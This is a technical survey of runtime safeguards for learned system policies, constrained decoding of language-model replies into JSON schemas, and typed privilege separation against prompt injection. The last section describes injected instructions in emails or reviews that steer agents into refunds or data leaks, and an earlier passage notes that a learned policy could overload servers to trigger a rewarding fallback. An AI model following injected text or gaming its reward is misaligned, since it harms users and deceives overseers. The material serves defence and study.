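In SmartHarvest, a one-second delay in the Model increased the 99th-percentile response time by up to 30% when the Actuator waited for the prediction. Separating the Model and Actuator loops reduced this effect by a factor of up to three, and assessing the model reduced the effect of a broken one by a factor of up to four. These safeguards required little code, since the SOL version of SmartHarvest, with the full set of checks, has 1,990 lines and the original had 1,900.

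The tests are good evidence that each check catches the fault it was written for. They are less informative about faults in production, because Wang and colleagues chose faults to match the checks. For instance, all the bad readings they gave SmartOverclock were outside the possible range. Wang and colleagues also tuned most of the settings by experiment, and the results don't show how well those settings would suit other workloads.

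### Training wheels for a load balancer

SOL's assessment checks whether the model is performing well. An earlier design checked only the state of the system, not the model's accuracy. *Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) compared that design to the training wheels on a child's bicycle, which let the rider wobble but not fall.

The learned component was a load balancer that decided which of ten simulated servers should handle each request and how long to wait before sending a duplicate to another server in case the first was slow. Duplicates help when the servers have spare capacity, but can overwhelm them under heavy load. The learned policy was in control as long as every queue contained fewer than 100 requests. Once a queue reached 100, a simple rule took over and sent each request to the shortest queue, without duplicates,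 until all the queues were empty. Emptying them completely kept control from switching back and forth around the threshold.

Training penalized the learned policy for every moment that the simple rule was active. Without the penalty, the policy could have learned to overload the servers to trigger the simple rule, because early in training the rule produced better rewards than the policy's own random choices. If a fallback improves the score of the component it replaces, training can reward that component for failing. SOL avoids part of this problem by comparing the policy's reward with the reward the normal speed would have produced.

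Mao and colleagues changed the workload three times without warning, altering the mix of request sizes, doubling the request rate and shuffling the server speeds. Each change triggered the simple fallback rule, after which the policy adapted. Queues stayed below 300 requests and response times below 100 milliseconds, although response times occasionally exceeded that limit at the start of training. When a policy was trained without the fallback, its queues grew without bound within the first 1% of the experiment. After adapting, the policy with the fallback had average and 90th-percentile response times about 10% to 12% lower than the best fixed rule on the two workloads the researchers compared.

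The threshold of 100 therefore triggers the fallback but does not limit the queues, which can grow to nearly three times that length before they shrink. Simplex, by contrast, rejects a command before it puts the machine in an unrecoverable state. The load balancer can wait until queues are long because they drain again, provided requests arrive more slowly than the servers together can process them. If demand exceeds total capacity, the simple rule fails too. Mao and colleagues noted that many computer systems have simple rules that are known to be safe, while self-driving vehicles have no fallback that is guaranteed to be safe.

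### Guardrails for learned kernel policies

SOL's agents run outside the operating system's kernel, the core software that shares the processor, memory and devices among programs. Researchers have also built learned policies for the kernel, where one bad decision can affect every program on the machine. *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies* (Saxena, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed "guardrails" for these policies. A guardrail specifies a property that should hold and one or more actions to take when it does not.

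The property has a trigger, which determines when to check, and a rule, which states what must be true. The trigger is either a timer or a call to a particular function. Rules can cover a policy's inputs (whether they resemble the training data), its outputs (whether they fall within legal bounds) or the behaviour of the whole system (whether any program waits too long for the processor). The action can log the violation, replace the learned policy with a known rule, retrain the model, or lower the priority of other tasks or even end them. Retraining also needs protection, since a malicious program could cause it repeatedly.

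Their example concerns LinnOS, which predicts whether a solid-state drive will answer a request slowly. If so, LinnOS cancels the request and sends it to a copy of the data on another drive. A "false submit" is a request that the model expected to be fast but that turned out to be slow. In simplified form, the guardrail is:

```
trigger:  every second
rule:     false_submit_rate <= 0.05
action:   ml_enabled = false
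```

The guardrail and LinnOS share a store that holds the two variables. LinnOS needs small code changes to write the error rate there and to check `ml_enabled` before it uses a prediction. The guardrail only changes this flag, so it has no effect on code that doesn't check it.

Saxena and colleagues criticised SOL for tying each check to a single agent, which makes it awkward to state requirements that depend on several learned components, such as giving every program a fair share of processor time. They also objected that developers using SOL must write every assessment function by hand. Short declared rules would help with both problems, but someone still has to choose what to measure and what value is acceptable, such as the 5% in the example.

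In the proposed design, a compiler would turn each declaration into a monitor inside the kernel, either as a kernel module or as an eBPF program, a small program that Linux checks for safety before running it. Saxena and colleagues published the notation and a preliminary experiment in which the LinnOS guardrail switched the model off and the average delay fell. Their talk slides list compiling guardrails for the kernel and tracking properties with little overhead among the open research problems. The experiment supports the value of this one fallback, but it does not show that the compiler can produce efficient monitors from arbitrary declarations.

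The proposal came from the Learning Directed Operating System project, which involves four American universities. The project's team reported on its progress in *LDOS*, a 2026 article for SIGOPS, the Association for Computing Machinery's operating systems group. Citing the 2025 proposal, the team wrote that it still needed monitors that run in the kernel. A new kernel designed around learned policies also remained a goal. The team reported more progress on checking policies during training. The four recent papers featured on the project's website concern memory systems and network performance.

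*C3* (Yang, Saxena and colleagues, 2024), which the team later developed into *Canopy*, is an example of checking during training. It starts from Orca, a learned controller that adjusts how much data a computer sends before waiting for confirmation. Orca's output *a* must lie between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies the amount suggested by a conventional algorithm, TCP Cubic, by 2^(2*a*). The learned part can therefore set the amount anywhere from a quarter of Cubic's suggestion to four times it. Even within this limit, Orca sometimes got stuck sending too little while the network had capacity to spare.

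Yang and colleagues added a verifier that takes a range of possible inputs and calculates a range guaranteed to contain every output. Suppose a rule allows outputs from −1 to 0 and the calculated range is −0.2 to 0.3. Their verifier measures how far the range extends beyond the limit, while an ordinary verifier would only report that the proof failed. Training then rewards the controller for reducing that distance. The 95th-percentile queueing delay fell by up to 78%, with about the same network use as Orca.

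If the verifier succeeds, it proves that a rule holds for every input in the range, including inputs that never came up in training. But a rule about the controller's output does not guarantee how the whole network will behave. Saxena and colleagues argue that monitors are needed even after verification, because any model used for verification only approximates the real system. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, call formal verification impractical for controllers of this kind, whose decisions affect their later inputs. Their system searches for conditions in which a given controller performs badly and protects against them at run time, without retraining the controller.

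### Late alarms and badly chosen thresholds

A monitor that measures harm can react only after some harm has happened. In one test of SmartMemory, the workload ran for 150 seconds, slept for 80 and then repeated, which made its memory use hard to predict. About 800 seconds in, the model was inaccurate for several epochs. With only the end-to-end check, the agent kept moving data according to bad predictions and took several minutes to bring slow-memory accesses back below 20%. When it also used model assessment, it switched to the default and avoided the violation.

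Averaging adds to the delay. Suppose LinnOS's false-submit rate jumps from 1% to 21%. An average over the past ten seconds passes 5% after two seconds, while a 60-second average takes 12 seconds. The timer can then delay the guardrail's check by up to another second.

Averaging over a shorter period lets the guardrail react faster but causes more false alarms. Suppose the drive receives 100 requests a second, the true rate of false submits is an acceptable 3%, and each check uses only the past second. About 8% of checks would find more than five false submits by chance, so the guardrail would almost certainly switch the model off within a minute. Averaging over ten seconds would reduce false alarms to fewer than one in a thousand checks. A false alarm has a lasting effect here because the published example has no rule for switching the model back on, so it stays off until someone intervenes.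 SOL's interception ends automatically once the model passes its assessment.

A threshold can also be so strict that it rules out the best policy. Mao and colleagues proved that if the best policy never leaves the safe states, restricting the learner to those states does not change which policy is best. But suppose the fastest way to handle a burst of requests is to let one queue briefly reach 120. With a limit of 100, the fallback would interrupt that strategy every time, and the penalty would train the policy to avoid it.

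Even a well-chosen number helps little if it applies to the wrong measurement. Suppose a customer's program only checks, over and over, whether a message has arrived. At a higher clock speed, it completes more instructions and keeps the processor busy, but the message arrives no sooner. SmartOverclock's reward would count the extra instructions as a gain, and α would be high because few cycles are stalled. The model assessment and the end-to-end check would both miss the waste because they treat processor activity as a sign of useful work.

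Thresholds can also conflict. If one guardrail requires short waiting times and another requires high processor use, correcting either violation may cause the other, and the system may swing between the two. Saxena and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem. They also suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them automatically as the system runs. This avoids early false alarms, but if the learned policy performs badly while the system is setting the limits, the system will accept that performance as normal.

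## Forcing a language model's reply into a declared format

SOL's Actuator receives a typed prediction, but a language model returns text. The wrapper around the email classifier catches a bad reply only after it arrives. Constrained decoding removes every choice that would break a declared format while the model is still generating its reply.

### From a schema to a mask

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The serving software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it picks a special token that ends the reply.

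Developers usually declare the format in JSON Schema. JSON is a text format for data that puts named fields inside braces, and JSON Schema is a standard notation for the fields and values that a piece of JSON may contain. Engineers already used such schemas to check finished documents. JSON Schema's *dottxt case study*, written by a company that builds constrained decoding software, describes using the same schemas to control how a model generates the document. For the support desk, the schema could be:

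```
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "priority": { "type": "string",
                  "enum": ["low", "normal", "urgent"] }
  },
  "required": ["priority"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` line holds the value set. The last two lines require the field and forbid any others. Apart from optional spaces, only three texts satisfy this schema.

A program called an engine compiles the schema into a form that it can follow character by character. Outlines, an open-source engine, builds a finite state machine, as *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) explains. Each state records how far the text has got, and each permitted character leads to another state. After `{"priority":"u`, for example, only `r` is permitted. A machine with a fixed number of states cannot track unlimited nesting, such as comments with replies that can have their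 own replies. To handle such nesting, an engine needs a context-free grammar and a parser that records which brackets are still open.

Before each token, the engine works out which tokens could continue the text. It sets the probability of all the others to zero, which is the mask, and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model would have answered "This email is Urgent!!" and its vocabulary happens to divide the JSON as follows:

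| Text so far | Tokens the mask allows | Token chosen |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{"` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `priority` | `priority` |
| `{"priority` | `":"` | `":"` |
| `{"priority":"` | `low`, `normal`, `urg` | `urg` |
| `{"priority":"urg` | `ent` | `ent` |
| `{"priority":"urgent` | `"}` | `"}` |
| `{"priority":"urgent"}` | the end token | the end token |

Only the fourth step involves a choice. If the model gives `Urgent` a probability of 0.60, `urg` 0.20, `normal` 0.12 and `low` 0.08, the mask removes the capitalized `Urgent` and rescales the other three to 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20.

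Real vocabularies complicate this because tokens do not match the parts of a grammar. `u` and `ur` may also be tokens, and one token may cover the end of a word together with the quotation mark and brace after it. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) presents a tool that works out in advance which sequences of grammar symbols the model's tokens can form, so the parser has less to check at each step. The paper also reports that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs.

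The mask requires the full list of probabilities at every step. In 2023, *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* noted that services such as OpenAI's did not give customers these probabilities, so the method could not be used with them. The large providers now apply the mask themselves.

If the engine enforces the schema exactly, every reply that finishes will satisfy it. But *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that a reply may still never finish, or may have the wrong meaning. A field that accepts any string lets the model keep writing until it runs out of tokens. The mask also lets the model mislabel an outage report as "low".

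### What providers guarantee

Developers can ask for the format in the prompt, switch on a mode that guarantees JSON syntax, or have the provider enforce a schema. According to OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, its JSON mode ensures only valid JSON, while Structured Outputs also makes the reply follow the schema. The difference matters for the support desk:

| Reply | Request in the prompt | JSON mode | Enforced schema |
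|---|---|---|---|
| `Priority: urgent` | Possible | Blocked | Blocked |
| `{"level":"urgent"}` | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| `{"priority":"Urgent!!"}` | Possible | Possible | Blocked |
| `{"priority":"urgent"}` | Possible | Possible | Possible |

Providers support different parts of JSON Schema. Suppose the desk adds a refund field that must be between 0 and 100. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists `minimum` and `maximum` as unsupported, along with string length limits and recursive schemas (those that refer to themselves), and a request that uses any of them returns an error. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* announced support for numeric limits and recursive schemas, and OpenAI's guide includes a recursive schema for building web pages. Size can also be a problem. *Please document allowed schema complexity*, a post on Google's developer forum, quotes a warning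 that the service may reject very large or deeply nested schemas, and complains that developers can find the limit only by trial and error.

Anthropic publishes its main limits, which include a maximum of 24 optional fields and 16 fields with more than one possible type per request. Each optional field roughly doubles the size of part of the grammar, since the engine has to allow for replies with and without it. Most of Anthropic's helper libraries can remove an unsupported rule, such as the refund limit, from the schema and add it to the field's description instead. Some then check the finished reply against the original schema. In this case, the mask guarantees that the refund is a number, but ordinary code has to check that it is at most 100.

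Even when a schema is supported, Anthropic does not guarantee the capitalization of `enum` values, so a reply may contain "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". The service reports no error, and a program that looks for an exact match will fail. Anthropic recommends ignoring case when comparing the values.

The guarantee also doesn't cover refusals or replies cut off at the token limit. If the model declines a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema, and Anthropic's service returns it with the same status code as a successful reply. The only sign of the refusal is a separate field that gives the reason generation stopped. A reply that reaches its token limit may break off at `{"priority":"urg`, which is not valid JSON. OpenAI's guide describes the same two exceptions, but it also lists "no need to validate" badly formatted replies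 as a benefit.

The calling code therefore has to look at the stop reason before it parses anything:

```
if the model refused:        use the fallback
if the reply was cut off:    retry with a higher limit, then use the fallback
otherwise:                   parse the JSON
                             check every rule that the mask left out
```

A new schema can also push a call past the two-second limit, because the provider has to compile it first. Anthropic keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, so a classifier that runs once a week would face this delay every time.

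### How masking changes the probabilities

The mask allows any token that can lead to a valid reply, however unlikely the model is to complete one after that token. Suppose a model writes two letters, and only AA and BB are valid. It begins with A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After A, it writes another A with probability 0.01 and otherwise writes B. After B, it always writes B.

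Without a mask, the model produces AA with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, BB with probability 0.1, and the invalid AB with probability 0.891. With the mask, both letters are allowed at the first step, so the model still begins with A 90% of the time, and the mask then forces a second A. The masked model therefore produces AA 90% of the time, even though BB makes up 0.1/0.109, or about 92%, of the valid replies the model produces without the mask.

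| Of 1,000 replies | AA | BB | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 9 | 100 | 891 |
| Mask | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| The model's own distribution, given a valid reply | 83 | 917 | 0 |

*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that this kind of masking, with or without a common technique for speeding up generation, samples from the distribution in the second row, not the third. Its experiments confirmed this in 33 combinations of grammar and model. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a model that would write "89,000" can't produce the comma, because the number format forbids it, and ends up with "890000" instead of "89000".

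A proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, seems at first to contradict this. They show that if the correct answer satisfies the constraint, and the prompt and any preceding reasoning stay the same, masking cannot make that answer less likely. For a valid reply y,

```
P_masked(y) = P(y) / (Z1 × Z2 × ... × ZT)
```

where Zt is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t on the way to y. No Z is greater than 1, so dividing by them can only raise the probability. For AA, Z2 is 0.01, which raises 0.009 to 0.9. For BB, both factors are 1, and its probability stays at 0.1.

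The proof is correct, but it assumes that an invalid reply is no better than a wrong one. If BB is the right answer, the model is right 100 times in 1,000 with or without the mask. However, the mask turns 891 violations, which the wrapper could have detected and handled with a retry or the fallback, into valid but wrong answers that it accepts. If AA is right, the mask raises the number of correct answers from 9 to 900. The conditioned distribution is therefore better only to the extent that the model's preference among complete replies predicts which one is correct.

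To correct the bias, a decoder would multiply each token's probability by the chance that the unconstrained model would then complete a valid reply. In the example, A gets 0.9 × 0.01 and B gets 0.1 × 1, which gives BB its 92%. For real grammars, calculating that chance exactly would require summing the probabilities of an enormous number of continuations.

The simplest alternative is to sample without a mask and discard invalid replies, which would take about nine attempts on average here. ASAp, an adaptive sampling method, uses earlier samples to adjust the probabilities for later ones. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found it up to 20 times slower than masking. Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which revise a sample repeatedly, took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid sample as SHIM, the method the paper proposes. Constrained adaptive rejection sampling discarded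 44% to 62% of its attempts.

SHIM trains a small model to estimate the chance of a valid ending from the parser's current position and the candidate token. It needs 1,000 sample replies for each grammar and language model, and then uses at most 1.25 times as much compute as masking. On grammars for database queries and for operations on binary numbers, its fullest versions reduced the distance from the conditioned distribution by a factor of four to five on average. *GrammarRL* (2026) uses more compute because it trains the language model itself, rewarding the complete replies it produces under the mask.

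Customers of a hosted model usually cannot install such corrections, but they can reduce the need for them by explaining the format clearly in the prompt. If the model would then follow the format nearly every time without the mask, the mask removes little probability, and the masked and conditioned distributions are almost the same.

### JSONSchemaBench

JSONSchemaBench tests how well engines handle the schemas that developers write in practice. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from sources such as public code repositories, tool definitions and server configurations. They compared four open-source engines (Guidance, Outlines, Llamacpp and XGrammar) with OpenAI's and Google's services.

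They measured coverage in two ways. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error, and empirical coverage is the share for which the model's output then satisfies the schema. The second divided by the first is the compliance rate. True coverage would require an engine to allow every valid output and block every invalid one, which no finite number of trials can establish. The results for simple tool definitions and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields were very different:

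| Engine | Tool definitions: accepted | Valid output | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| Llamacpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Google | 86% | 86% | Under 1% | – |

The open-source engines all ran the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, while the two services used their own models, so these rows are not directly comparable. The figures also date from early 2025, before Google added several of the missing features. Still, they show two ways an engine can handle a rule it cannot enforce. OpenAI rejected most of the large schemas, and its outputs complied with all those it accepted. XGrammar accepted more than two-thirds of the large schemas, but most of its outputs were invalid.

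A second test used the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 categories of rules with examples of valid and invalid data. XGrammar failed to compile a schema in three categories but let invalid data through in 38. Guidance failed to compile a schema in 25 categories and let invalid data through in one. XGrammar tends to accept schemas it can't fully enforce, while Guidance tends to reject them, so a program that relies on XGrammar also needs to check the finished reply.

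Speed depends on how an engine treats steps with only one allowed token. In the email example, six of the seven steps are like this, and Guidance fills in their tokens without running the model. On the tool definitions, it took 6.4 milliseconds per token after the first, against 15.4 for the model without a mask and about 30 for Llamacpp and Outlines. But it was slower to produce the first token (0.24 seconds against 0.10 without a mask), so a ten-token reply would take about 0.30 seconds with Guidance and 0.24 without a mask. Outlines needed 3.5 seconds to compile the schema, which alone would exceed the support desk's limit unless the program compiled it beforehand.

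To test how a mask affects quality, Geng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B three reasoning tasks and asked for a JSON object with a reasoning field followed by an answer. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.1% without a mask and between 81.6% and 83.8% with one, depending on the engine. On the other two tasks, accuracy either stayed the same or rose by up to 3.3 percentage points, again depending on the engine.

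### Returning the errors to the model

*Good-Enough Structured Generation* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) used the same 9,558 schemas to argue for checking replies after the model writes them. Its program lets the model write freely and runs an ordinary JSON Schema validator on the result. If validation fails, the program sends the errors back to the model and asks again, up to five times.

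| Model and method | Valid on first attempt | Valid in the end | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, provider's mask | 50.2% | 50.2% | 1.7 s |
| GPT-5 nano, validation feedback | 86% | 94% | 3.6 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, provider's mask | 77.9% | 77.9% | 1.9 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, validation feedback | 91% | 98% | 3.1 s |

A validator can apply all of JSON Schema, including rules that a context-free grammar cannot express, such as a field that becomes required when another has a certain value. Masking engines also do poorly on long patterns that need too many states. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* reports coverage as low as 50% for some popular engines, compared with 95% for validation with feedback, which typically adds one to three seconds.

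Most of this advantage came before any feedback. GPT-5 nano satisfied 86% of the schemas on the first attempt with no mask, whereas the 1B model in JSONSchemaBench satisfied only 13% of the large GitHub ones. Feedback helped mainly on hard schemas. On those with more than 500 fields, GPT-5 nano reached 86.6% with plain retries and 92.1% with retries that included error messages. On tool definitions, it reached 98.8% with either method.

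A schema that the provider rejects produces an error the first time a developer tries it, and the developer can then simplify it, so the 50% does not mean that half of all calls would fail in production. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark counts every schema equally, though real use may concentrate on schemas that masking handles better or worse than average. They acknowledge, too, that models have seen far more JSON than text in an unfamiliar notation. For the email label, whose schema every provider supports, masking is the better choice, because 3.6 seconds is too long and the feedback loop can still end without a valid reply. For a 500-field form with no urgent deadline, validation with feedback is more attractive. The two methods also work well together, with a mask enforcing the basic structure and a validator checking the rest.

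These coverage figures do not measure whether the values are correct. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) measures correctness separately by comparing each field with a known answer.

### The dispute over answer quality

In 2024, Tam and colleagues reported that models reason less accurately when they must answer in a set format. An engineer at the company behind Outlines replied that poor prompts and schemas had caused the loss. Studies from 2026 have partly settled the question by separating the effect of the prompt from that of the mask.

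*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on mathematics, science questions, logic puzzles and writing, in four formats. On the reasoning tasks, the six open models' accuracy fell by an average of 3.9 percentage points when the prompt asked for a format. Adding a mask lowered it by another 1.6 points. The mask raised the share of validly formatted replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy was 55.7% with it and 57.3% without it. Free text had the highest accuracy, at 61.5%.

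Three newer closed models, GPT-5.4 nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format, and some improved. With a JSON mask, they did about as well as in free text or better. But with an XML mask, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in mathematics was 59 points lower than in free text, because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as a promise to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained it for JSON only. All three models are small and fast, so the results may not apply to the largest ones.

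By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that models were at least as accurate with the mask as without it. They tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, including several from the Qwen3.5 family released in 2026, and used the same prompt and expected format in both conditions. Accuracy rose most, by up to 17.4%, when the schema also contained something known about the answer. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of four names, and the schema required exactly four letters. When the reasoning was already written, this constraint raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.9%.

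Both studies attribute most of the loss to the prompt. Much of their disagreement about the mask may come from how they score replies. Nguyen and colleagues mark a correct answer as wrong if a program cannot extract it from the reply, so a mask raises the score by making answers readable. Lee and colleagues search an unreadable reply for the answer, or have another model judge it, so the mask does not raise their scores in this way. The first method is closer to the conditions in an agent system, where the next step usually has no such judge, but the second is better for measuring whether formatting interferes with reasoning.

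Other results are mixed. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), a mask reduced the first-attempt accuracy of Hermes-4-405B from 92.5% to 35.0%. But across all models in that benchmark, average accuracy fell by about two points on one type of record and rose by about three on another. Hermes's large drop may be due as much to the particular engine and settings as to masking. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) accordingly measures the model, prompt, schema and decoding software together as a single system.

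The most reliable remedy is to let the model finish reasoning before the format applies. When Lee and colleagues had a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second call, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in two. The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens. Nguyen and colleagues tested a single-call version that turns on the mask only after the reasoning ends, which added fewer than 15 tokens.

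A cheaper option is to put a reasoning field before the answer field, but the fields may not be written in that order. Anthropic's service writes required fields first, so if the answer is required and the explanation is optional, the model produces the answer before the explanation. Anthropic also warns that asking for step-by-step reasoning in a field may lead to a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

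### Why a schema needs "unknown"

Nguyen and colleagues' proof assumes that the correct answer satisfies the constraint. When it does not, masking reduces the correct answer's probability to zero. For example, an email might contain only an attached photograph that the classifier cannot open. Without a mask, the model might assign probability 0.90 to a reply explaining that it cannot classify the email, 0.06 to "low", 0.03 to "normal" and 0.01 to "urgent". The explanation violates the format, so the wrapper would use the fallback. The mask removes the explanation and rescales the other probabilities, so the program receives "low" 60% of the time, and nothing in the output shows that the model could not classify the email.

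Adding "unknown" to the `enum` makes the honest answer valid again. The wrapper should treat "unknown" like a violation, by applying the fallback or passing the email to a person. The prompt also has to explain when to use the new value. If the model would write "unknown" with a probability of only 0.001 because the prompt doesn't mention it, the mask would still return it only about 1% of the time. Lee and colleagues excluded masks without any format instructions from their study because the output was incoherent.

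Required fields cause the same problem when the information is missing. If a schema requires a delivery date, the model will supply one even when the email contains no date. SubQ's *Structured outputs*, the documentation of a smaller provider, advises developers to specify a value for such cases, such as 0 for a sum of money that does not apply, but a later program may mistake that 0 for a real amount. JSON's `null`, which means no value, avoids the confusion, although on Anthropic's service every field that accepts either a number or `null` counts towards the limit of 16.

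The model may also return "unknown" too often. If it does so for 300 of 1,000 emails and staff can label 280 of those at a glance, the schema is sending people easy work that the model was supposed to do. The support desk can check for this by having someone label a sample of the "unknown" emails. Labeling a sample of the other emails would show how often the model should have returned "unknown" but did not.

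## Typed answers from a model that reads untrusted text

A schema that limits a model's reply to a few values also limits what an attacker can send through that model. In a prompt injection attack, someone places instructions in text that a language model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them instead of doing its task. This works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.

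### Separating reading from acting

Suppose the support desk turns its classifier into an agent that can look up customer records, issue refunds and send replies. The same model then reads emails from strangers and chooses which tools to use, so an instruction hidden in an email could trigger a refund. Developers can train a detector to flag such emails, or train the model to ignore the instructions. However, *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) notes that attackers who adapt to these defences can still get past them.

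A more dependable defence is to have a model without tools read the untrusted text, and a separate model that never sees the text use the tools. Simon Willison, a software developer, proposed this in 2023 as the "dual LLM pattern", and called the first model "quarantined" and the second "privileged". An attacker who takes over the quarantined model controls only its answer, so the remaining risk depends on where the system sends that answer.

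In the strictest version, the acting model never sees the answer either. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how ordinary code can store it in an opaque variable, which the acting model can refer to by name but cannot read. To show staff a summary of an email, the agent would do the following:

1. The acting model asks for a summary of the email, to be stored as `$SUMMARY`.
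2. The reading model writes the summary, and ordinary code stores it.
3. The acting model calls the display tool with `$SUMMARY` as the message.
4. Ordinary code replaces the name with the text and runs the tool.

The stored text can still do harm when it reaches its destination. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a formal account of agents that fix their plan in advance. An injection cannot add a tool call to such a plan, but it can change the plan's values. In one example, the reading model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. If the program tags the notes and everything computed from them as private, a monitor can block the reply, but it will also block a legitimate reply that draws on the same notes.

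Opaque variables also prevent the acting model from making any decision that depends on the text. For example, an agent that has to fix a bug can only guess what is broken if it can't read the bug report.

### The handoff schema

Type-directed privilege separation, the method that Jacob and colleagues propose, lets the acting model see some answers, as long as they belong to one of four types:

| Type | Permitted values | Possible use at the support desk |
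|---|---|---|
| Integer | Whole numbers | Order number |
| Floating-point number | Numbers with a fractional part | Amount charged |
| Boolean | True or false | Whether the customer attached a receipt |
| Enum | One of a fixed list of texts | "refund", "repair", "question" or "unknown" |

A developer writes and vets every value in the enum, so the attacker can make the model select "refund" but cannot add words to it. The contract excludes free text because it can express any instruction, and no filter reliably separates harmless sentences from harmful ones.

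The reading model returns a set of fields that Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. The provider's constrained decoding enforces the handoff's schema, which can combine several fields into an object or an array. Arrays must have a small maximum length, because a long list of permitted values could spell out a message that the acting model might decode. The handoff can also include opaque variables for text that the agent has to pass on without reading. The acting model can send information freely to the reading model, which has no tools to misuse.

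### How many bits an answer can carry

An answer chosen from k values carries at most log2(k) bits. A set of n such answers has kⁿ possible combinations, so it carries at most n × log2(k) bits. If the reading model assigns one of the four request types above to each of ten emails, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible results, so the answers carry at most 20 bits. Letting the model also choose how many answers to return, from none to ten, adds less than half a bit.

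At seven bits per character, 20 bits is less than three characters of text, while a 200-character reply could carry 1,400 bits. The attacker would also need the acting model to interpret the ten labels as a code, but has no way to explain the code to that model.

The calculation needs a finite set of values. Jacob and colleagues' general rule allows any integer, and a sufficiently long integer can encode any text. They argue that the acting model will treat a number as a number, which is plausible but less certain than a limit on size. Declaring a range restores that limit. For example, an order number between 100,000 and 999,999 carries just under 20 bits.

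Limiting the range is less effective for floating-point numbers. The usual 64-bit format has about 2⁶² different values between 0 and 1, so an answer in that range could carry about 62 bits. Rounding helps much more. An amount from 0 to 100 dollars, rounded to the cent, has 10,001 possible values and can carry about 13 bits.

Even a one-bit answer can cause harm if it triggers a consequential action. If the agent pays a refund whenever the reading model answers "true" to "Is this customer entitled to a refund?", an attacker only needs to make the model answer "true". Restricted types stop the attacker from adding actions that the developer did not provide for, but a false answer can still select the wrong action because it can satisfy the type without being correct.

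### Three agents with typed handoffs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents, each in a conventional version and one with typed handoffs.

The shopping agent chooses products from a simulated shop that includes customer reviews. For each review, the reading model returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model receives the median of each score and the number of reviews. With nine reviews, an attacker who controls one can move a median only as far as the next score in the sorted list.

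The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. The reading model converts the other person's messages into a list of one-hour slots from a fixed set. It puts the meeting's description and location into an opaque variable, which ordinary code copies into the calendar entry.

The bug-fixing agent needs the most elaborate schema. The reading model explores the code and reports the kind of bug, the expected size of the repair and a list of relevant code regions. Each region has a file number, a first and last line, and a role such as "suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that has never seen the bug report uses these answers to write three repair plans in ordinary English. A judge that has seen the report compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The acting model can read a detailed free-text plan because the model that wrote it saw no untrusted text.

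| Agent | Tasks completed, conventional | Tasks completed, typed | Attacks succeeding, conventional | Attacks succeeding, typed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping (500 requests) | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Calendar (100 email threads) | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Bug fixing (180 reports) | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The first two agents lost nothing because a score or a time slot contains nearly everything the acting model needs. The bug-fixing agent lost 23.3 percentage points, about a third of its completed tasks. A bug report often describes what the program should have done, which a list of line numbers cannot express. Jacob and colleagues also had to do considerable testing on separate bug reports to find a schema that worked even this well.

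The zeros in the last column follow from the design, and the tests mainly confirm that the programs implement it correctly. The zeros cover only the attacks the researchers counted, such as creating an unrelated file in the code. An attacker who misleads the reading model into reporting the wrong lines could still waste the agent's time or cause a bad repair. Jacob and colleagues treat such deception as separate from prompt injection and do not claim to prevent it.

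### Typed questions about web pages

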